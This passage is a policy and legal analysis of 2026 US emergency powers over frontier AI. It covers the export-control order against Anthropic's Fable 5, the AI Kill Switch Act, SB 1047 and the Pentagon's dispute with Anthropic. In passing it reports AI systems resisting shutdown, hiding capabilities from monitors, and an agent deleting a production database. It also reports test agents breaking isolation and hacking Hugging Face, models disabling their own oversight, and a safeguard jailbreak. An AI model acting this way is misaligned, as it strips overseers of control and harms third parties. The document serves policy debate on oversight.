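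Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

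Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but they are specific enough for the government to repeat. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing center judged the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

The government can reasonably reply that a bypass matters for what it might expose later as well as for what it has exposed so far. Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, although no tester had done so. But if the possibility of a worse jailbreak justifies a recall, it justifies recalling every frontier model, because no developer can rule out such a jailbreak. Anthropic similarly warned that this standard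 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and that this order did not meet that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power of that kind in an essay days before the letter arrived. The blogger thezvi argues similarly in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, but says that there was no jailbreak in this case.

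In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for joint research. None of these terms came from a published standard. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticized the policymaking as ad hoc and transactional.

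### Whether using a model is an export

The most serious legal objection is that Anthropic exported nothing. The Canadian engineer in Seattle types a question to Fable 5, the model runs on a server somewhere, and she reads the answer. The order is lawful as applied to her only if something in that exchange counts as a release of controlled technology. There are three candidates:

- **The weights.** Rozenshtein considers these the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. But the engineer never receives them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
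- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If she asks for help with a controlled hacking tool and gets it, that answer might qualify, and Anthropic has plainly released it to her. Her request for a dinner recipe would not. A ban on all answers therefore needs a further premise, that the model's filters cannot reliably hold back the dangerous ones, and that was the fact in dispute.
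- **Access as such.** On this theory Anthropic exports the model by letting her use it, whatever she asks. The order needed this theory to cover ordinary users, and it has the least support in existing law.

BIS had taken the opposite position on access for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau did not already have it.

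The government's best answer is that users can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access to the model transfers at least part of the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a problem with the distillation argument in how the rules treat ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not the object code it is converted into for machines to run, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from object code to source code. If that laborious route does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology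 is not a release.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "plausible," but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The text did little to support the government's legal position, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular outputs or naming any controlled item they would help someone build.

A second difficulty is that the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, while the military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries. The government can reply that the regulation refers to diversion, and that someone in Beijing could end up using an account in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license worldwide.

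Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely, but that exception is hard to reconcile with its main argument. If letting the public use Fable 5 does not release the technology, it is difficult to argue that such use published the technology.

The order also raises a question about the government's motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies, and Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove retaliation, since Amazon's warning concerned only Fable 5, but a court hearing a constitutional claim would want an explanation.

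A published control would have avoided some of these problems. Mayer Brown points to a holding category in the export regulations where BIS could list models with defined technical features, so that every developer would know which models were covered. The department would still have needed to show that access to a model is an export.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to vacate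 the order, with a preliminary injunction to follow.

Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act claim is the strongest, since it raises the question of what counts as an export. The statutory exemption is an obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim relies on that law's protection for "informational materials," but Lutnick had not based the order on IEEPA.

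The controls ended a week after Legion sued. Published coverage mentions no ruling, dismissal or withdrawal, so the case's status in December 2026 is uncertain. If it is still pending, the government will presumably argue that it is moot because Legion has its access back. Legion could answer that the department ended the order voluntarily and could send another letter at any time. Courts sometimes accept that answer, particularly for orders too short to litigate while they last, such as this 18-day one.

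### What export controls can do about compute

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transaction covered by Lutnick's letter: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Each involves a foreign country or a foreign person. A training run in Ohio by U.S. citizens and permanent residents involves neither, so a letter of this kind could not stop it, however dangerous the model.

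The department could still hinder the Ohio developer. It could require a license before foreign engineers work with the unfinished weights, which might badly slow the training run if those engineers are a large part of the team. It could prevent the developer from copying the weights to a data center in London. Once the model was finished, the department could try to block foreign customers, on the same contested theory of access.

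Export controls have a much stronger legal basis when applied to chips, which are physical goods that cross a border. But a license requirement for chip exports limits computing power abroad, and a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China may well go to an American data center. The department also could not use an export license to hold up chips arriving in Ohio from Taiwan, because those are imports.

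The June order did not reduce anyone's compute either. It stopped one company from offering inference on two models, and even that effect depended on Anthropic's inability to tell which users were foreigners. Anthropic kept its other models running, could use the machines that had served Fable 5 for something else, and trained the new classifier while the order was in force. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can check them next time, an identical order might leave the models running for most Americans.

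The threat of a letter may affect domestic developers more than the letter itself. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the request rested on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest. Officials could make a similar request of the Ohio developer on the twelfth day of its run. Export laws would not let them enforce the pause, but the developer would know they could try to cut off its foreign customers the day it released the model.

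## The case for a new emergency statute

The June order lasted 18 days and settled little about the government's powers. To get two models offline, the Commerce Department had to treat their use as an export, a theory no published ruling has tested. Supporters of a new law, including Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, regard the episode as their best evidence. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) called export control "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and argued that it left officials no middle option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown.

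### What existing law lacks

The strongest argument for a new statute is that it would give the president clear authority. An order under a law that expressly covers AI systems would fall in Justice Jackson's first category, where presidential power is greatest. Government lawyers would not have to find a foreign interest in the property, such as a London bank's lien, or claim that they were allocating chips to national defense. Clear authority would also speed compliance, because a company that doubts an order's legality has a reason to delay while its lawyers argue.

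A statute can also name the official who decides. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five officials without designating a lead. The June order came from the Commerce Secretary, who is not one of the five.

A statutory trigger for emergency orders would have changed the June dispute more than anything else. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was, but no legal standard specified how serious it had to be to justify an order. If a statute defined the trigger, developers would know in advance what could lead to an order, and judges could compare the government's evidence with the text. Judges also need a way to hear the case. The Export Control Reform Act removes most of the usual judicial review, but a new law could name a court and set a filing deadline.

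Laws written specifically for AI do not fill this gap. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found that seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. The only American one is a California law that requires a provider to revoke a customer's license if the customer disables the system's labeling of AI-generated content. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but give the officials who receive the reports no power to stop the model. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no provision on halting a system.

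Lieu compares the power he wants with recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison works well for a model that people are already using, but less well for a training run, because the run has not yet produced anything to recall.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: which companies and which incidents

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the new powers through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects civilian networks.

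The text from Congressman Ted Lieu's office defines an AI system that meets the $100 million compute test as "covered technology." A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned the required $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

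Counting only the previous year's revenue could exclude new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, Anthropic could not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 before January 2027. Officials also know the least about new models. The department could treat successive versions as one technology, or fix the definition in the rule that it must issue within 90 days of enactment and update every year.

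Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the system. In writing that rule, it would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model's responses, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

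The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
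- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario." Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires anyone to have suffered harm. The Secretary could therefore act against a deployed model that was hiding a dangerous ability before it hurt anybody, which is a strength of the bill. But this also makes the trigger broad. Lieu describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a credential problem. The agent was arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Few people would want the government to shut down a frontier model over that incident, but the definition of a loss-of-control scenario would not prevent a shutdown.

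The list also covers misuse by people poorly. If terrorists tricked a model into helping them make a pathogen, the second kind of incident might apply, but only after ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bypass of Fable 5 had caused no such harm, and Amazon's researchers found it by probing the model, which seems to be the kind of testing the bill excludes. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 episode and a breach involving OpenAI's models, but the bill's text would probably not have authorized the June order.

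### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order can require the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." That might mean suspending one customer's agent in the case of the deleted database, or a full shutdown if a model had copied its own weights to an outside server.

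The text does not require the Secretary to try milder measures first or explain why they would fail, although Lieu describes it as a rule to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The department must consider the graduated steps when it writes the rule on shutdown capability, but they do not bind the Secretary in an emergency.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of how it has been operating. It must also notify operators and users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, and reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model that misbehaved, and lets the company restart it if the order was a mistake. Perez finds no other American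 proposal with this requirement.

Suppose an order arrives at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and must obey the order in the meantime. If it files right at the deadline, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also seek review in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the Secretary's answer.

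Anthropic had no comparable route in June. But the bill gives the court no deadline or standard for judging the order, so a shutdown could last for months before a ruling unless the judges suspended the order.

The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain an off switch, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is about fifteen days' revenue from the system. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its system takes in about $27 million a day, so paying the penalty could cost it less than a full shutdown. The department would then have to rely on the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance.

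The bill's exception for technical defects might matter more than the size of its penalties. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency could therefore argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

### Whether the bill would cover the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face ended the intrusion but could not tell where it had come from. Four days passed before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source.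 Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that one of the models involved had not yet been released.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. But the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, so the sponsors had apparently settled most of the text before they knew about the incident. That may explain why the bill's definitions fit the incident badly.

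Whether the bill covers OpenAI's unreleased model is the smaller difficulty. On a narrow reading, OpenAI was not a covered entity for that model because it offered the model to no third party and earned nothing from it. The government could answer that OpenAI was a covered entity because of its commercial models, and that the bill requires such a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity," whether or not customers use it. The government's reading is reasonable because an unreleased model can easily pass the $100 million test.

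The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI said that this one "occurred during an internal evaluation." The government would reply that the test did not extend beyond the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running when the agents attacked.

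The government has the more sensible argument, and a court might well accept it. But a law meant to provide clear authority should not leave this much room for dispute about the event its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it. Excluding only events that stay inside the test environment would solve the problem.

The order would also have come late. For four days nobody knew which company to send it to, and the bill would then have given OpenAI another 15 days to report. By that time Hugging Face had ended the intrusion itself. The Secretary could still have ordered OpenAI to keep the models offline until it had repaired its test environment. That might have been worth doing, since *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during tests.

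### No power over training and no time limit

Rep. Ted Lieu did not intend the bill to cover training. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC in August, in remarks reproduced by his office. He said the power to stop a model is for flaws that turn up after the company has completed it.

The bill would therefore do nothing about the Ohio training run. By the twelfth day, at $1.44 per chip-hour, the run has used about $41 million of computing, less than half the threshold. No outside customer has access to the model, and alarming results in a safety test are not a covered incident. The developer could finish the run and release the model, and the Secretary could not act until a covered incident occurred.

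Under the bill, a shutdown order can be issued only after an incident has occurred, though some descriptions obscure this. Lieu writes of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk," and the press release quotes supporters who say much the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* more precisely describes a shutdown order "after a serious incident." The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in the part about the company's shutdown capability.

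Lieu also acknowledged that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that has published its weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines.

An order stays in force until the Secretary withdraws it, and the bill does not require the Secretary to review it or to specify what the company must do before it can restart the system. Lutnick's letter in June also applied "until further notice," so on this point the new statute would repeat a weakness of the old one. The 60-day filing period makes the problem worse because it runs from the date of the order. A company might accept a shutdown and spend three months fixing the fault, only for the Secretary to still refuse to let it resume. By then it would have missed the deadline for the one form of judicial review that the bill provides.

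### Two bills that start earlier

In August 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by wide margins. The bill covered training, and would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began to train such a model. Perez explains that this meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. The developer would have had to state in advance the conditions under which it would do this, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required operators of computing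 clusters to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Under SB 1047, the Ohio developer would have had a working way to stop its run from the first day, but no official would have had the power to order the stop. The state Attorney General would have enforced the developer's duties, but on the twelfth day the developer would have decided whether to pause, under conditions it had written itself. The AI Kill Switch Act gives an official the power to order a stop but does not cover the training run or the cluster. A federal statute that could stop the Ohio run would have to combine the two measures.

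The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, focuses on the period before a model's release. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and provide code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban on release includes publishing the weights, so the bill covers open-weight models before they spread.

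The ban, however, applies only to developers that do not take part in the program. A participating developer whose model failed every test could still release it, because the department would have no power to refuse. The department would report the results to the developer and use them in its recommendations to Congress, which would have to include options for preventing or managing superintelligent AI, possibly through nationalization. The bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could perhaps demand the Ohio developer's unfinished weights on the twelfth day, but it could not order a pause.

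Even without an emergency power, the program would address part of the problem officials faced in June, when they had to judge a model within days of its release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before release important but insufficient and wants the government to collect reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would add those reports.

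The Senate bill also leaves Congress with more control. The Energy Department could not change the 10^26 threshold without a joint resolution, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no sunset, and the Department of Homeland Security would itself redefine every year which companies and systems are covered.

### Orders to the companies that control the infrastructure

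Perez thinks an order to the developer alone may not be enough to stop an agent. The model may run on one company's servers and the program that directs it on another's, while other companies supply the chips and electricity. If the developer stops the model, the program may carry on with instructions it has already received. No law he examined allows officials to order a halt at several of these points at once.

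He proposes that Congress authorize emergency orders to infrastructure providers. The agency that oversees an AI system could order cloud companies, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specified activity. It could do so when the interruption is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm, so officials would not have to wait for an incident to end.

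Each order would have to identify the activity it restricts, give reasons, and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to state the conditions for resuming the activity and name who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The companies involved could get prompt review, and they would have agreed on an interruption plan before the system went into use.

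Perez cites the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." An AI agent that depended on several companies could present the same problem and leave less time to persuade reluctant companies.

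The proposal corrects the clearest faults of H.R. 9917, particularly its late trigger and open-ended orders, but it leaves much for Congress to decide. Perez does not say how short the period should be, and the United States has no agency charged with overseeing frontier AI systems. The power he proposes covers "agentic activity," so it would not clearly apply to an ordinary training run, even though the cloud companies he wants to include could often stop one. It also would not have helped Hugging Face much at first because, as Perez writes, a stop cannot be directed at conduct that no one has observed, and for several days nobody had connected the intrusion with OpenAI.

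### The argument over the bill

Supporters of H.R. 9917 emphasize the duty to maintain an off switch at least as much as the government's power to order its use. In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight. If deployed systems behaved this way, legal authority would be of little use without a shutdown mechanism that the model could not defeat. Perez's incident data support this, since the missing element in most of the cases involving autonomous systems was technical.

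The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is strong support for imposing the duty on companies, but the poll does not measure how many of those voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when a company must use the capability.

Critics argue that a required off switch would itself be dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. On this view, attackers will look for the off switch as a point of failure in systems that banks and power grids increasingly rely on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t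 stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline.

The comparison between H.R. 9917 and the Clipper Chip is weaker than it first appears. The chip gave the government its own access to encrypted messages, whereas the bill would leave the shutdown control with the company. Companies can usually already stop a model running on their own servers, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in a few hours without any such law. The article accepts that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while the bill would affect whether a service is available.

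The risk of a false order is more serious. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted." He would require authentication of every stop command. The bill has no such requirement, though the department could presumably add one by rule.

CyberScoop also objects that revenue and computing cost are poor measures of danger, that CISA would have too much discretion, and that foreign governments may avoid American agents if Washington can have them turned off. The first objection is fair, but it applies less to the order than to the duty to prepare for one, because an order also requires an incident. The third is a real commercial cost, and the June order, which cut off users everywhere, has probably imposed some of it already. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a related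 worry among business customers about continuity. The bill mentions backup systems only as something for the department to consider, and customers would learn of a shutdown after the order was issued to the company.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the chamber in the new Congress.

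Lieu will also have to deal with a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and as introduced it would bar states from imposing new obligations in those areas. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed.

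## The case against emergency power over AI

Most of the debate over H.R. 9917 is about how a shutdown power should work, but some critics oppose giving the government any such power over AI. Some argue that officials will abuse the power or never give it up. Others argue that licenses, laws and agreements control AI better than an order issued in a crisis. The limited-government groups that make the first argument often reject the second, because they dislike licensing as much as emergency orders.

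### Why critics expect abuse

In 2023 two analysts from Americans for Prosperity and its foundation criticized President Biden in The Hill for using the Defense Production Act to collect reports from AI developers. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* argues that Congress grants emergency powers for sudden crises, but Presidents increasingly use them to address old problems or impose policies they prefer. The analysts cite Biden's plans to forgive student loans and to require vaccines or tests at large employers, both of which the Supreme Court blocked. They add that AI is here to stay, so treating it as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and gives the President economic powers that belong to Congress.

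The concern that emergency powers outlast the emergency is stronger for AI than for most subjects. A steel strike ends when the two sides settle, but AI models keep getting more capable, so a President could truthfully certify every year that the danger had grown. With a fixed compute threshold, the power would also cover more models each year without a new vote in Congress. Officials would have little reason to let the power lapse, since the public would blame them for any disaster that followed and would hardly notice the useful models that a halt had prevented.

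The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, warns in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that companies will build less in the United States if a President can decide alone that their industry is close enough to national defense to control. It compares the DPA with the 2001 authorization for the use of military force, another open-ended grant that Presidents later read broadly. The group would let the President keep acting alone in a narrow set of defense cases, and would require Congress to approve new interpretations or put a time limit on them.

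Part of NTU's case is weaker now than when the group made it during the Biden administration. NTU doubted that AI had much to do with national defense and pointed to an unclaimed $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. By February 2026, the military wanted an AI model so much that the Secretary of Defense was threatening to use the DPA.

Civil-liberties groups worry more about whom officials would choose to punish. An emergency order names a particular company, and so few companies build frontier models that a Cabinet secretary would know each one's lobbying, politics and government contracts. An official could also use the power without ever issuing an order, because a developer that stood to lose thirty days of computing might make large concessions in an unrelated negotiation. In 2026 the Defense Department put roughly this kind of pressure on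 Anthropic, although it used other laws.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms let the department use Claude for things that ordinary customers could not do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the department asked Claude to do.

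In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Both sides also argued their case in the press.

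Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the DPA, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

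Rozenshtein wrote the next day that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as indispensable. He also thought the DPA threat could mean that Hegseth wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, or that he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. The Act's broad wording gave Hegseth a fair argument for the first demand, but the second looked much more like forcing a company to make a new product. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

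Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

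The paperwork came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated March 2 and a formal determination that Hegseth signed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, neither of which requires a declared emergency. He never invoked the DPA. One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 effort to keep sabotaged equipment out of national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in both a federal district court and the D.C. Circuit on March 9. The American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute filed separate briefs supporting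 Anthropic, according to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil-rights cases.

### Two courts on the question of retaliation

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under section 3252 and both social-media directives. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

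The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term made it untrustworthy, and that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin found two problems with this. The government had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. Anthropic had also kept the same restrictions for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum then listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

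Lin also held that Anthropic had a right to be heard before the government acted, and that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Nothing in that section allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. But she left the department free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

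Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 law, upholding the exclusion on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2-1 opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 definition to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He thought the definition was met because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. He agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety but found that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception or subversion, and she warned that any replacement supplier would also have to choose between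 accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated.

Under Katsas's reading, a company that maintained an off switch to comply with the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) might give the Pentagon an argument for excluding the company. Michael had worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working, and Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" in the department's systems.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive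 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### How far the dispute supports the critics

The dispute is good evidence that officials will use national security powers against an AI company that publicly defies them. They announced the penalty before anyone had written the memorandum meant to justify it, and Hegseth's boycott went well beyond what section 3252 allows.

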